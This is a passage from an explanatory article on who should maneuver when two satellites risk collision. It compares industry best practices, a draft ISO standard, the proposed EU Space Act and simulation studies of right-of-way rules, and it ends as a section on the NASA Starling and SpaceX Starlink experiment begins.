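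Three pairings show how the families differ: an automated satellite meeting a manually operated one, two automated satellites meeting each other, and a crewed space station meeting an automated satellite.

A random draw decides who moves in all three cases. But half the time the manual satellite has to move, though its operator may need days to plan, or the space station has to move when the automated satellite could have done so easily.

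An auction suits a conflict between a manual operator and an automated one. If a maneuver costs the manual operator $10,000 and the automated one $100, the manual operator could pay the other a few thousand dollars to move, and both would be better off. They first need to know who has to move if they don't reach a deal, since otherwise each may expect the other to pay. Two automated satellites would also need software that can bid in a common format, and money is a poor basis for deciding who moves when one side has a crew aboard.

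An impact-based method would usually have the automated satellite move in the first pairing, provided its maneuver has less impact. Between two similar automated satellites, the impacts may be so close that the choice depends on whose estimate the operators use. Michel and Bertrand therefore accept such estimates only if everyone uses the same standard model and has all the data for it. Sharing the maneuver avoids the choice, but it requires both satellites to move in every pairing, including the crewed one, and is safe only with a joint plan.

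Rules require the least discussion. In Michel and Bertrand's procedure, one operator alerts the other and they exchange tracking data. They assess the danger, apply the agreed rule and confirm the result to each other. The operator that maneuvers reports back afterward. Software could handle every step, but a simple rule doesn't account for whatever is unusual about the encounter.

A single rule can also end in a tie, so Michel and Bertrand suggest a series of rules applied in order. In their example, satellites A and B both belong to public bodies, so the first rule, that private satellites give way to public ones, doesn't settle the conflict. Under the second rule, the satellite with more fuel gives way, so B moves because it has more. A private agreement between the two operators would override both rules and could require A to move instead.

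### The Space Safety Coalition's table

The Space Safety Coalition brings together satellite operators, manufacturers and tracking companies. In 2019 its best practices left the question of who moves for future work. The May 2024 edition, the Space Safety Coalition's *Best Practices for the Sustainability of Space Operations* (2024), sorts spacecraft into five classes:

- **Nonmaneuverable:** unable to change its orbit enough to affect safety.
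- **Minimally maneuverable:** able to change its orbit only very slightly, for example by varying its air drag.
- **Manually maneuverable:** able to change course easily and at short notice.
- **Automated:** able to decide on an avoidance maneuver without a person confirming it.
- **Crewed:** carrying people, and presumed able to maneuver.

The table below gives the mover for each pairing.

| | Minimal | Manual | Automated | Crewed |
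|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonmaneuverable** | Minimal | Manual | Automated | Crewed |
| **Minimal** | Satellite entering or leaving its mission orbit; otherwise the operators decide together | Manual | Automated | Crewed, unless otherwise arranged |
| **Manual** | | Satellite entering or leaving its mission orbit; otherwise the operators decide together | Automated | Crewed, unless otherwise arranged |
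| **Automated** | | | Set by prior agreement | Crewed, unless otherwise arranged |
| **Crewed** | | | | The operators decide together |

In general, the more capable spacecraft moves. Satellites that cannot maneuver are unable to yield, but the rest of the ranking is a policy choice. Crewed spacecraft are expected to move, and the coalition explains that they often prefer to because it gives them the most control over the danger.

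The table allows three exceptions. Operators can agree on something else in advance, an operator can choose for itself when both satellites are its own, and two operators can negotiate a different answer if their work or resources justify it. Operators of automated satellites should also publish peer-reviewed information on how their system works and make agreements with other operators. OneWeb lacked that kind of information about Starlink in 2021.

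One clause about crewed spacecraft could lead both spacecraft to maneuver, which the rules are meant to prevent. Before a high-risk conjunction that both sides acknowledge, the uncrewed satellite should not maneuver unless the operators have agreed otherwise. But an operator that repeatedly tries and fails to reach the other should move its spacecraft. Because the clause applies to either operator, both should maneuver when messages fail in both directions. This may have happened with China's space station and a Starlink satellite in July 2021. Naming only one side in the clause as the one to move would fix this.

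The 2024 edition lists 42 endorsing organizations, including Iridium, Intelsat and Planet. SpaceX is not among them, although the table assigns much of the maneuvering to satellites like those SpaceX operates.

### The draft ISO standard

ISO began from a similar table and tried to make it more precise. *Space systems — Space Traffic Coordination* (2025), the third committee draft of ISO standard 9490, has six classes. A satellite counts as maneuverable if it can reduce the danger as required within one revolution of Earth (about an hour and a half in low orbit), and as minimally maneuverable if it needs longer. This time limit is easier to measure than the coalition's term "easily".

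The sixth class comes from splitting automated satellites in two, according to whether a computer on the ground or on board works out the maneuver. When uncrewed satellites from different classes meet, the one lower on this list moves:

1. Nonmaneuverable
2. Minimally maneuverable
3. Maneuverable
4. Automated on the ground
5. Automated on board

When two satellites in class 2 or class 3 meet, the one entering or leaving its mission orbit moves. Otherwise, the operators agree between themselves which one moves. Two satellites in the same automated class rely on a prior agreement or on coordination at the time.

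The split between ground and on-board automation is hard to justify for satellites in near-constant contact with the ground. Under the draft, right-of-way between two equally agile satellites would depend on where each one's computer is located.

ISO also reverses the coalition's default for space stations, which it calls "inhabitable". A station still moves for a satellite that cannot maneuver or can barely do so. Any other uncrewed satellite passing through must stay at least 10 kilometers away. If both are in their mission orbits, the station's operator chooses who moves. SpaceX's exclusion zone extends only 5 kilometers above and below a station, so it would not meet the draft's requirement if the 10 kilometers apply in every direction.

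Three further recommendations cut across the ranking:

- An object outside its mission orbit should move.
- A large constellation should give way.
- When a private and a public satellite in the same class meet, the private one should move.

These rules can contradict each other. If a manually operated satellite climbs through a large automated constellation, the climbing satellite should move under the first recommendation, but the constellation's satellite should move under the second recommendation and the table. The draft doesn't specify which takes priority, so each operator could refuse to move and cite the standard in its defense.

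Any agreement or discussion between the operators overrides the table. The table also doesn't apply when one operator runs both satellites and prefers another course of action, or when spacecraft are meeting to dock.

The draft requires operators of automated satellites to report whether the system is working. A note adds that they should explain how it works, share avoidance plans at least 12 hours before maneuvering, and check afterward that the maneuver reduced the risk. But the binding minimum for sharing any planned maneuver in low orbit is only one hour, so a satellite that decides late could comply with the standard and still give a slower operator little warning.

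Every operator must also answer emergency requests within an hour, at any time of day, and this requirement may do more for safety than the ranking. The reply can be automatic and need only confirm that the message arrived and that a full answer will follow.

### What the constellation operators signed

Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX have signed a less prescriptive text, *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators*. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), an engineering society, coordinated the work. Version 3.0 appeared in May 2026.

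If a conjunction involves another working satellite, the operator should contact the other operator and find out whether that satellite can maneuver. If it can, the two operators should coordinate a response, but the text doesn't specify which satellite should move. Operators that expect frequent conjunctions with each other should work out their procedures beforehand.

The document comes closest to assigning the duty to yield in the case of satellites in transit. It advises operators choosing an orbit to budget fuel on the assumption that the satellite passing through is nominally responsible for avoiding a collision. A later passage softens this by describing its guideline as "not designating who maneuvers but who is granted greater say", and gives that greater say to the satellite already on station. The signatories explain that the operator of an agile or heavily automated fleet may prefer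 to make the avoidance maneuver itself.

The proposed rule describes well how SpaceX already works with other operators, but giving one operator a greater say helps only if the operators talk. When they can't reach each other, the only remaining instruction is to carry out a planned maneuver if the collision probability is still above the threshold at the decision deadline. The recommended threshold is 1 in 10,000 for everyone, so two operators with the same data and no contact could both follow this instruction and move their satellites.

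The text offers a partial remedy, in which a published maneuver works as a commitment to yield. It tells operators to publish their planned maneuvers, and adds that other operators will expect them to follow through and will have arranged their own maneuvers around those plans.

### Satcat's working version

An online service called Satcat has turned the coalition's rules into software. According to Satcat's *Rules of the Road*, the service first assigns responsibility for each conjunction based on how well each satellite can maneuver. The assignments are advisory, and an operator that can't carry out its part should contact the other operator directly.

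Operators then declare their intentions by labeling the ephemerides they upload. The label "routine" commits the operator to keeping the satellite on its orbit, and Satcat shows that the operator does not intend to act. If a file is labeled for collision avoidance, Satcat shows that the operator does intend to act. If a file has no label, the intention is undetermined. Everyone in the conjunction can see these declarations, so the operators don't have to reach each other by phone. This would have helped ESA in 2019, because SpaceX's last message about Aeolus was several days old by the time ESA had to decide.

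Satcat's label is misleading when an operator uploads a plan for routine orbit maintenance, because it also shows that operator as intending to reduce the collision risk. A maintenance maneuver may have nothing to do with the conjunction, and one by Iridium 33 brought it closer to Cosmos 2251. The other operator should check the new path before relying on the label.

Satcat displays "Assumed to mitigate" for a satellite with automatic avoidance, because its operator is not expected to upload an intention. The assumption is usually sound for Starlink, but it is based on the satellite's class, not on whether the system is switched on. SpaceX had disabled automatic avoidance on Starlink-44 before it approached Aeolus, and did the same for Starlink-1546 at OneWeb's request. In either case, an operator relying on the assumption would have been wrong unless someone had updated the satellite's class.

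### The same three encounters under each text

| Text | Automated and manual | Two automated | Crewed and automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Safety Coalition | Automated moves | Only a prior agreement decides | Crewed moves, unless otherwise arranged |
| ISO draft | Automated moves, though a recommendation may point to the other | On-board moves for on-ground; otherwise the operators agree | Automated stays 10 km away in transit; otherwise the station chooses |
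| AIAA | Operators coordinate; satellite on station has more say | Same | Same |
| Satcat | Automated assumed to move | Both assumed to move | Automated assumed to move, but crewed needs coordination |

The answer is clearest for the first pairing. It matches what Starlink already does, because Starlink maneuvers at collision probabilities far below the coalition's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

However, giving the maneuver to the satellite that can decide last means that the slower, manual operator has to let its own decision deadline pass and trust the other side. Under the coalition's table, the Starlink satellite would have had to maneuver in OneWeb's 2021 encounter. That would have given OneWeb a better reason to wait, but it would also have needed some sign that the Starlink satellite was going to act.

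The Aeolus case is more troubling. The coalition's rules would have required Starlink-44 to move whether its automatic avoidance was on or off, because the satellite was also leaving its working orbit. ESA would then have held its course while the paging bug kept SpaceX's operator unaware of the danger. The ISO draft's requirement to reply within an hour would have been more useful, because ESA could have told from a missing reply that something was wrong at SpaceX.

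The written rules offer the least guidance when both satellites are automated, the pairing that matters most as more constellations launch. The coalition requires an agreement but doesn't say what happens without one. ISO's recommendations can settle some conflicts, such as those between a large constellation and a small one or between a private satellite and a public one. They don't settle a conflict between two large private constellations when each satellite is in its own working orbit. Satcat would show both satellites as assumed to move, which correctly warns that both might maneuver but doesn't settle which one should.

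Michel and Bertrand consider a rule effective only if it always produces a decision. Their cascade would meet this standard if its last step compared something that always differs between two satellites, such as their catalog numbers. New satellites may not have a catalog number yet, so each would need one before its first conjunction. AIAA already recommends arranging temporary or permanent catalog numbers before launch.

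The third pairing shows a disagreement about who should protect a crew. If the operator of a crewed station follows the coalition's table and SpaceX follows its published policy of giving every crewed station the right-of-way, both expect to move. The coalition's exception for "other arrangements" would cover this if the station's operator knew SpaceX's policy and relied on it. NASA has a signed agreement with SpaceX, but if China has one, neither side has made it public.

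### Facts that only one side knows

A rule about who yields is only as reliable as the facts it uses. The rules Michel and Bertrand describe use several kinds of facts, some of which are easier for the other operator to check than others.

Under geometric rules, the satellites' paths determine who yields, and both operators need to know those paths anyway. A version of "priority to the right" would always give an answer and be simple to program. But it could unfairly make the same operators yield again and again, because satellites doing a particular job often have to use a particular type of orbit.

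Size and mass are usually known, though some operators would refuse to share them for commercial or political reasons. Remaining fuel is harder to verify. Outsiders can estimate it from past maneuvers, but nobody could inspect the tank, so an operator could understate the figure to avoid moving. An impact-based method has the same problem because it depends on costs, lost service and remaining lifetime.

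Giving priority by mission type would require someone to rank the missions. Michel and Bertrand compare the idea to priority for ambulances, and ask whether science satellites would qualify. The rule would settle few conflicts, since most future satellites will have the same mission, carrying communications. Michel and Bertrand also consider the Space Sustainability Rating, a score for how responsibly an operator runs a mission. Giving better-rated satellites priority would reward good behavior, but only rated missions could use the rule.

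AIAA says operators may keep the condition of a satellite's commercial equipment secret, but should report whether the satellite can still maneuver and whether they can still produce an ephemeris. The coalition's ranking requires little more than these two facts and the satellite's class. But the operator usually supplies the class, which can change between "manual" and "automated" from day to day.

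### A reward for being hard to maneuver

The coalition's table and ISO's both penalize operators for improving their fleets. An operator that automates its fleet must then yield to every manual satellite, and one that installs a better thruster must yield to every satellite with a weak one. Michel and Bertrand cite earlier work by Nag on operators that systematically exploit the rules to shift the burden of avoidance onto others.

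To estimate the incentive roughly, suppose a manual operator faces 100 conjunctions a year that require a maneuver, all with other manual satellites, and has to move in half of them. At $1,000 per maneuver, that costs $50,000 a year. If it automates, the table requires it to move in all 100, so its total cost stays the same only if automation halves the cost of each maneuver. Automation may well save that much in staff time, so the penalty probably won't stop large fleets from automating. It could matter more to a small operator deciding whether to pay for a better thruster.

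The arrangement is also unfair by Michel and Bertrand's definition, because the same operators always yield. They would accept some imbalance if no operator suffered substantially on average, or at least not compared with its direct competitors. Nobody can judge a rule's effects from its wording alone, so they set up a project to simulate different rules.

There is still a good argument for having the more capable satellite move, because it can usually do so at lower cost and with less risk of failure, and a failed maneuver harms everyone in orbit. The coalition wants every satellite above 400 kilometers to be able to avoid collisions in time, and AIAA recommends designing satellites to handle late warnings. Minimum standards like these would prevent operators from gaining the right-of-way by leaving out thrusters altogether, although operators could still delay automation.

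### The EU Space Act

Of these proposals, only the EU Space Act would have the force of law. Article 103 of the European Commission's June 2025 draft covers right-of-way. The member states' governments then began rewriting the text in the Council of the European Union, which must agree on the law with the European Parliament.

The Council of the European Union's compromise version of the *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (March 2026) keeps the Commission's numbering but skips from Article 101b to Article 105, so Article 103 is no longer in its old place. Its absence there doesn't show that the governments gave up on right-of-way, because the compromise also adds new articles to the safety chapter, including one on maneuverability.

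Other parts of the compromise would support a right-of-way rule. An EU agency would keep a database of contacts for warnings about dangerous conjunctions. Satellites would need to be able to maneuver, though research and education satellites between 400 and 600 kilometers could be exempt if their operators track them precisely and explain why the satellites cannot maneuver. Authorities could order an operator to stop breaking the rules, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its certificate. The law would also cover foreign operators that provide services in the EU, but not satellites used only for defense.

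The proposed EU Space Act is not close to adoption. The Council of the European Union (2026) reports that by May 2026 its working party had met nine times on the proposal under the Cypriot presidency. The Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026) quotes the Council's list of the main open issues, which include satellites with both civil and military uses, the division of powers and the treatment of foreign operators. Right-of-way is not on that list. De Selding reports in *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back* that on May 29 the Council found the text not ready and passed it to the incoming Irish presidency.

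Parliament has moved faster on the proposed EU Space Act. Its industry committee adopted a position in November by 72 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions, and backed opening negotiations with the Council, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). But in December EU governments rejected a third rewrite of the act, according to SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026).

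### Binding rules or operators' choice

The operators who wrote AIAA's text argue that guidelines generally work better than fixed regulation. They write that satellite technology changes faster than lawmakers can act, so regulations soon go out of date and can lock in old equipment. They also warn that each country might write its own rules, leaving operators with contradictory requirements. They add that operators already have a strong reason to keep their orbits safe, because their business depends on it.

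The argument that changing technology will make rules outdated is persuasive against some of the proposals. ISO's distinction between ground and on-board computers already looks doubtful, and it would be worse as law. The argument is much less persuasive against a plain tie-breaker such as "the satellite with the lower catalog number moves," which will make as much sense in twenty years as it does now.

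Self-interest gives operators a reason to follow a convention they already share, but it doesn't settle which one they should adopt, because each would prefer one that makes the other operator move. Voluntary rules also apply only to the operators that sign them, and an operator that publishes no contact details is unlikely to have studied the coalition's table.

Michel and Bertrand thought in 2021 that a general legal framework was not foreseeable. They expected a few agreements between the largest operators to cover most conjunctions, and suggested that smart contracts, which software carries out automatically, could apply them. These agreements would cover encounters between major fleets but would do little for the hundreds of small operators whose satellites pass through those fleets. Nobody would have the authority to penalize an operator that withheld data.

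A right-of-way law that covers only one region could conflict with rules used elsewhere, and both satellites could stay on course because each operator expects the other to yield. The law would be safer if it gave right-of-way only between operators it covers. With any other operator, they would either have an agreement or plan to yield. This would be unfair to them, and European governments already worried about foreign competition might reject it for that reason.

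Binding rules and private agreements can also work together. The coalition and ISO both let operators override their tables by agreement, so a law could do the same and apply a default rule only when talks fail. Neither text defines when talks have failed. A law might provide that if the operators have published no agreement 24 hours before closest approach, the satellite with the lower catalog number moves and the other holds. The law would also have to specify the data and the collision probability that trigger the default.

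## Simulations of competing right-of-way rules

A simulation can apply several right-of-way rules to the same traffic and count how often each operator would have to maneuver. Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues compared five rules this way in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, using VESTA, a model of orbital traffic built at Georgia Tech.

In VESTA, one program has data on every satellite and applies the rule for both sides. This is good for measuring the burden a rule imposes, but it can't show whether two operators applying the rule separately would agree on which satellite yields.

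### Five rules and one year of traffic

The study simulated one year, starting with the 5,824 satellites working in low orbit at the start of 2023. It excluded debris, as well as conjunctions within each of the five largest constellations, which a single operator can resolve. The program issued a warning 72 hours before closest approach if the collision probability exceeded 1 in 100,000. One satellite maneuvered 24 hours before closest approach, with a target miss distance of 10 kilometers.

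One rule made the heavier satellite move, and another made the lighter one move. A third made government satellites move first, and a fourth made commercial satellites move first. Under these two rules, if both owners were of the same type, mass decided which satellite moved. The fifth rule made the US satellite move. If a tie remained, the satellite with the lower catalog number, usually the older one, had to move.

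| Who moves | University | Civil government | Military | Commercial | Total maneuvers | Total change in velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier satellite | 0 | 849 | 306 | 8,592 (88%) | 9,747 | 22.6 km/s |
| Lighter satellite | 207 | 1,122 | 364 | 8,023 (83%) | 9,716 | 26.6 km/s |
| Government first | 17 | 788 | 576 | 8,153 (86%) | 9,534 | 21.5 km/s |
| Commercial first | 10 | 144 | 15 | 9,999 (98%) | 10,168 | 25.9 km/s |
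| US satellite | 205 | 1,178 | 389 | 8,033 (82%) | 9,805 | 26.8 km/s |

Commercial satellites make most of the maneuvers under every rule because they are 86% of the fleet. The total number of maneuvers varies by only about 7% across the rules, but the number made by the smaller groups varies much more. Military satellites, for example, maneuver 576 times under one rule and 15 times under another.

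The heavier-moves rule makes commercial operators do more of the maneuvering because a Starlink satellite, at 260 kilograms in the model, weighs more than many of the small satellites it meets.

These totals are high partly because the threshold is low. Only 13% to 14% of the simulated conjunctions reached the more usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. Nearly every simulated warning also led to a maneuver, whereas real operators often find that the risk has fallen by their decision deadline.

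Borowitz and colleagues suggest that the lighter-moves and US-moves rules are the fairest because they bring each group's share of the maneuvers closest to its share of the satellites, but their counts don't clearly support this. The gaps between the two shares, added up across all four groups, total 9.5 percentage points when the lighter satellite moves and 7.4 when the heavier one does. The lighter-moves rule looks fairer mainly if fairness means that every group makes some of the maneuvers, since university satellites never move under the heavier-moves rule.

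The study assumed that every satellite can maneuver, though it acknowledges that many built by universities have no thrusters. In a later study, the same group classed university satellites, along with those of the imaging company Planet, as minimally maneuverable. A rule requiring the lighter satellite to move would often assign the maneuver to satellites like these. Any workable version would have to exempt them, which would shift some maneuvers back to heavier satellites.

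### More change in velocity, less fuel

Engineers measure the size of a maneuver by how much it changes the satellite's velocity. The lighter-moves rule required a larger total change than the heavier-moves rule, 26.6 kilometers per second against 22.6, yet the study found that it used less fuel. For a small maneuver, the fuel burned is roughly

$$m_{\text{fuel}} \approx \frac{m\,\Delta v}{g\,I_{sp}}$$

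where *m* is the satellite's mass, Δ*v* is the change in velocity and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity at Earth's surface. *I*<sub>sp</sub>, the specific impulse, measures how much push an engine gets from its fuel. The study used 200 seconds for conventional thrusters and 5,000 seconds for the gentle, efficient engines common in large constellations.

A 260-kilogram satellite with an efficient engine would burn about 14 grams of fuel to change its velocity by 2.6 meters per second. A two-ton satellite with conventional thrusters would burn about 122 grams to change its velocity by only 0.12 meters per second. Having the lighter satellite move therefore increases the total change in velocity but saves fuel.

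That explains how the two measures can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't explain the totals in the table. Commercial satellites, which include the large constellations, account for slightly less change in velocity under the lighter-moves rule than under the heavier-moves rule. The whole increase comes from the other groups, whose average rises 22-fold, from about 0.12 meters per second per maneuver to 2.7. Borowitz and colleagues write that low-thrust maneuvers need only about 20% more change in velocity.

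The most likely explanation is that the program gave every satellite a low-thrust engine in that run. The only other run with the same jump is the US-moves run. If the noncommercial satellites had kept their average of 0.12, the lighter-moves total would have been about 22.2 kilometers per second, slightly below the heavier-moves total.

The fuel result probably still holds. Per kilogram of satellite, changing velocity by 2.7 meters per second with an efficient engine uses almost as much fuel as changing it by 0.12 meters per second with a conventional one, so which rule uses less fuel still depends on mass. The study charts fuel use by satellite but gives no total for each rule, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

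### When some operators don't comply

The one-year study assumed perfect compliance. Borowitz and colleagues dropped that assumption in their later study, which simulated one month of a more crowded future with 67,626 objects, most of them in planned constellations. It compared three rules:

- **Maneuverability:** the more maneuverable satellite moves, as the Space Safety Coalition proposes.
- **Geometry:** both satellites move, in directions set by their positions at closest approach. In the simplest case, the higher one speeds up and climbs while the lower one slows down and drops.
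- **Equal split:** both satellites move, one up and one down, and each makes half of the total change in velocity.

With full compliance, the expected number of collisions was close to zero under all three rules. The two rules that move both satellites required about twice as many maneuvers as the third.

The study then simulated operators ignoring the rule at random. When 75% complied, the geometric and equal-split rules led to an expected four or five collisions a year. When 50% complied, those rules led to an expected 8 to 11 a year, and the maneuverability rule led to 0.55.

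Most of that difference comes from what the researchers assumed the other satellite would do when one did not comply. Under the maneuverability rule, if the designated satellite did not move, the other moved whenever it could. Under the other two rules, if one satellite did not comply, neither moved. That assumption is harsh, because a satellite that climbs as planned still creates part of the planned separation even if its partner stays on course.

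The simulation favors the maneuverability rule by assuming that the backup satellite's operator knows when the designated satellite won't move. ESA didn't have that knowledge in 2019, when its messages about Aeolus went unanswered. In practice, a backup operator who guesses wrong may maneuver at the same time as the designated satellite. The study would count that as safe even if the two maneuvers canceled out, because it adds up collision probabilities only for conjunctions in which neither satellite moved.

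In two other runs, whole groups of operators ignored the maneuverability rule. When China's planned Guowang constellation never moved, Starlink, Amazon's Kuiper and smaller operators took over its maneuvers. The expected number of collisions was only 0.018 for the month, mostly from a single conjunction with a probability near 1 in 100. When only US operators complied, 219 conjunctions went unresolved and the risk rose to one or two collisions a year. These runs are more realistic than random compliance, since other operators could learn that a particular fleet never gives way. They support a law that covers only some countries, provided the operators under it know which others they can't rely on to yield.

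The study also shows that when most satellites belong to the same class, the tie-breaker decides most conflicts. About 95% of the objects had automatic collision avoidance, so the maneuverability rule ranked both satellites equally in most pairs, and this time the one with the *higher* catalog number had to move. The researchers had given Guowang the highest block of numbers, a choice they note was arbitrary, and it made more than half of all maneuvers.

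### Splitting one maneuver between two satellites

An equal split ignores any difference between the two satellites. Rubio, Biondi and colleagues at the Spanish company GMV and the Polytechnic University of Milan developed a way to divide the work according to how much each satellite contributes to the danger (*Fair Shared Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre for Active vs Active Conjunctions*, 2024).

Each satellite fires once, along its direction of travel. For given firing times, the method looks for the velocity changes that minimize

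$$\Delta v_1^2 + \Delta v_2^2$$

while meeting a chosen limit on miss distance or collision probability. It repeats this for many combinations of firing times and selects the one with the lowest overall cost:

$$J = w_1\left(\overline{\Delta v}_1^{\,2} + \overline{\Delta v}_2^{\,2}\right) + w_2\,\frac{\overline{\Delta t}_1 + \overline{\Delta t}_2}{2}$$

Barred velocity changes are in units of 100 millimeters per second, and barred times before closest approach are in hours. The weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> express the operators' priorities. Both satellites move early if only fuel counts, and as late as their engines allow if only waiting counts.

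The fair version fixes the ratio between the two velocity changes in advance, so that satellite 2 makes η times the change that satellite 1 makes:

$$\eta = \frac{R_2}{R_1}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr} C_2}{\operatorname{tr} C_1}$$

Here *R* is a satellite's radius and tr *C* is the sum of its squared position uncertainties in three directions. A satellite does more of the avoidance maneuvering if it is larger or if its position is less certain.

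Rubio and colleagues tested this on a real conjunction between Starlink 3173 and Taijing 2-04, an imaging satellite, on January 30, 2024. The predicted miss distance was 141 meters, and the collision probability was about 1 in 500. The Starlink satellite had a radius of 4.43 meters, compared with 3 meters for Taijing 2-04, and slightly greater uncertainty, so η was 0.64. The demonstration used the rounder values of 0.7 and 0.05 and required a miss distance of 1.5 kilometers.

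At 0.7, if both satellites moved at about the same time, each saved 40% to 60% of the velocity change it would have needed alone. At 0.05, the satellite with the larger duty saved at most 20% and the other more than 80%. In both cases the savings add up to about 100%, so sharing the maneuver splits the required velocity change between the satellites but doesn't reduce the total.

The method's objective hides this because it squares the velocity changes. One satellite that changes its velocity by 40 millimeters per second scores 1,600. Two satellites that each make half that change score only 800 in total, but if they are alike, together they burn the same amount of fuel as the one. If the objective were total fuel, one satellite moving alone would always do at least as well as two under this model. Sharing therefore has to be justified by fairness or by letting operators wait longer. It does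 let them wait longer. At 0.05, the satellite doing most of the maneuvering had to move at least 1.6 orbits before closest approach, while at 0.7 it could move later.

Without a fixed ratio, the method assigns more of the work to whichever satellite moves first, because an early maneuver achieves more per unit of fuel. This gives operators a reason to stall. Rubio and colleagues warn that each might wait for the other until no maneuver is enough. The fair version fixes the ratio and removes this incentive, because delay increases the fuel both satellites need in the same proportion.

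But it gives operators a reason to understate their uncertainty. If Taijing's operator halved its stated position uncertainty, η would fall from 0.64 to 0.16, and Taijing's share of the total velocity change would drop from 39% to 14%. Some operators already publish uncertainties that are too small, apparently without any such incentive.

Sharing the maneuver also requires close coordination. In *Collision Avoidance with Collaboration between Operators*, Capus (2023) optimized maneuvers by both satellites and advised operators to redo the analysis if the timing changes by more than five minutes. Capus also proposed a central "Middle Man" between the operators.

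### How one rule can give two answers

Borowitz and colleagues needed each satellite's mass, owner type and country to run the one-year study. They combined Space Force data with a satellite database from the Union of Concerned Scientists and another from ESA. The sources sometimes disagreed, and some facts were missing from all of them. The researchers filled the gaps from websites and news articles, then put everything into one authoritative spreadsheet. They warn that real operators might lack a shared list like this and could disagree about who is responsible for moving.

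Suppose satellites A and B both follow the rule that the lighter one moves, but their operators use different databases. One lists A's mass with a full fuel tank and the other without.

| | Mass of A | Mass of B | Who must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database 1 | 150 kg | 165 kg | A |
| Database 2 | 180 kg | 165 kg | B |

If A's software uses database 1 and B's uses database 2, both satellites move. If they swap databases, both hold. Each agent applies the same rule correctly, so both would pass a compliance test.

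Ambiguous ownership can cause the same trouble. Some satellites serve both military and civilian users, and some universities share satellites with companies or governments. Under the government-first rule, a civil agency might expect a dual-use satellite to move because the agency's database lists it as military. If the satellite's operator lists it as commercial, that operator expects the civil agency's satellite to move, so neither satellite moves.

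In the earlier payoff example, each operator loses $500 on average when a rule works. When the operators disagree about who should yield, each loses $38,000 on average, assuming they are as likely to both move as to both hold. Disagreeing in one conjunction in 75 would double the average loss under the rule, but they would have to disagree in about 45% of conjunctions to do as badly as they would with no rule. An imperfect rule is still worth having, but consistent data may matter more than the choice of rule.

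The text of a rule can also be inconsistent. The one-year study ranks university and commercial satellites in one order when it describes the owner-type rules and in the opposite order in its results tables. The maneuver counts suggest that commercial satellites moved before university ones in both runs. In the later study, the geometric rule has a tie-breaker for the very rare case where the calculated distance to the crossing point is exactly zero. The main text has the satellite with the higher catalog number slow down, but a figure caption has it speed up. If one satellite's engineer followed the text and the other's followed the caption, both satellites would maneuver in the same direction.

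The two studies also use opposite catalog-number tie-breakers. In a conjunction between satellites numbered 55,000 and 95,000, both move if the first follows the one-year study's rule and the second follows the later study's, and neither moves if they swap rules. A tie-breaker based on catalog numbers therefore works only if operators agree on whether the satellite with the higher or lower number yields.

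Geometric rules don't need databases of mass and ownership, but they depend on accurate tracking. Suppose the rule is that the higher satellite climbs. If A's data put A 20 meters above B while B's data put B 10 meters above A, both satellites will climb. This kind of disagreement is most likely when the vertical gap is small, which is also when a mistake is most dangerous.

### The Darmstadt simulations

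VESTA gives both sides the same data. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt designed Rules4CREAM, a project for ESA, to allow for differences in data. Michel and Bertrand describe a model that can give the two sides tracking data of different quality, from rough public orbits to precise onboard positioning, and can vary how well the operators communicate. They planned to test the rules on cases where the two sides' data conflict.

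Their 2021 paper reports results about traffic because the team was still building its model of how operators decide. A one-year simulation of the satellites active at the end of 2020 produced 53,008 passes closer than one kilometer, including 659 closer than 100 meters. Most passes between satellites of the same operator were between Starlink satellites.

*Simulation of satellites and constellations for the assessment of collision avoidance operations* (Burgis, Rohrmüller and colleagues, 2022) presents the orbit model, which is meant to produce a realistic mix of encounters rather than forecast particular ones. The model holds each orbit fixed for between an hour and a day and then updates all of them together, so it can simulate a year of traffic in less than a day of computing. In a comparison with tracking data from a Starlink launch in November 2019, the simulated satellites climbed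 to their orbits much as the real ones had.

Neither paper was meant to rank the rules. *Assessment of rule-based operations of manoeuvers avoiding collisions between active spacecraft* (2021) describes the project's planned measures, which include satellite lifetime lost to fuel use and lost mission time. These would show the burden on operators better than a count of maneuvers.

The Darmstadt team then worked with the company OKAPI:Orbits to build a coordination service. *CASCADE* (Radtke, Kebschull and colleagues, 2023) describes how the service lets pairs of operators agree on their own rules and use a simulation tool to estimate the effects beforehand.

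When the service detects a conjunction between two active satellites, usually three or four days ahead, it opens a case marked "unassigned". One operator should accept responsibility for acting, if necessary, by a first deadline. The second deadline is for deciding whether to maneuver, and the third is for maneuvering. The third deadline can be half an orbit before closest approach for a satellite with chemical thrusters, or a day before for one with a small electric engine.

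The service treats who would move and whether anyone needs to as separate questions. If the operators in the mass example used it, either both or neither would accept the case, and they would discover their disagreement with days to spare. They wouldn't need identical databases for this check.

Disagreement about risk is harder to detect. One operator could accept a case and later decide from its own data that no maneuver is necessary, while the other sees a serious danger and holds its course. Participation is voluntary, and the service cannot penalize an operator that accepts a case and then does nothing.

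## The flight experiment between NASA's Starling and SpaceX's Starlink

NASA and SpaceX have tested voluntary coordination in orbit, using satellites that plan and fly their own maneuvers. Starling, a swarm of four NASA satellites, launched in July 2023 to test whether a group of spacecraft can navigate, communicate and steer with little help from the ground, according to NASA's *What is Starling*. NASA planned to fly it at 555 kilometers, among the Starlink satellites. The agency's collision analysts advised going ten kilometers higher, SpaceNews reported, but Starling still ended up at the edge of Starlink's highest shell.

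Hejduk and colleagues write that the industry had known for some time that two such fleets would be hard to keep apart, but that nobody had needed a solution until these two were orbiting near each other. NASA, SpaceX and Emergent Space Technologies, which supplied Starling's flight software, began working on one in the summer of 2021. The US Commerce Department contributed some money and took part as an observer.

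### Why existing screening was too slow

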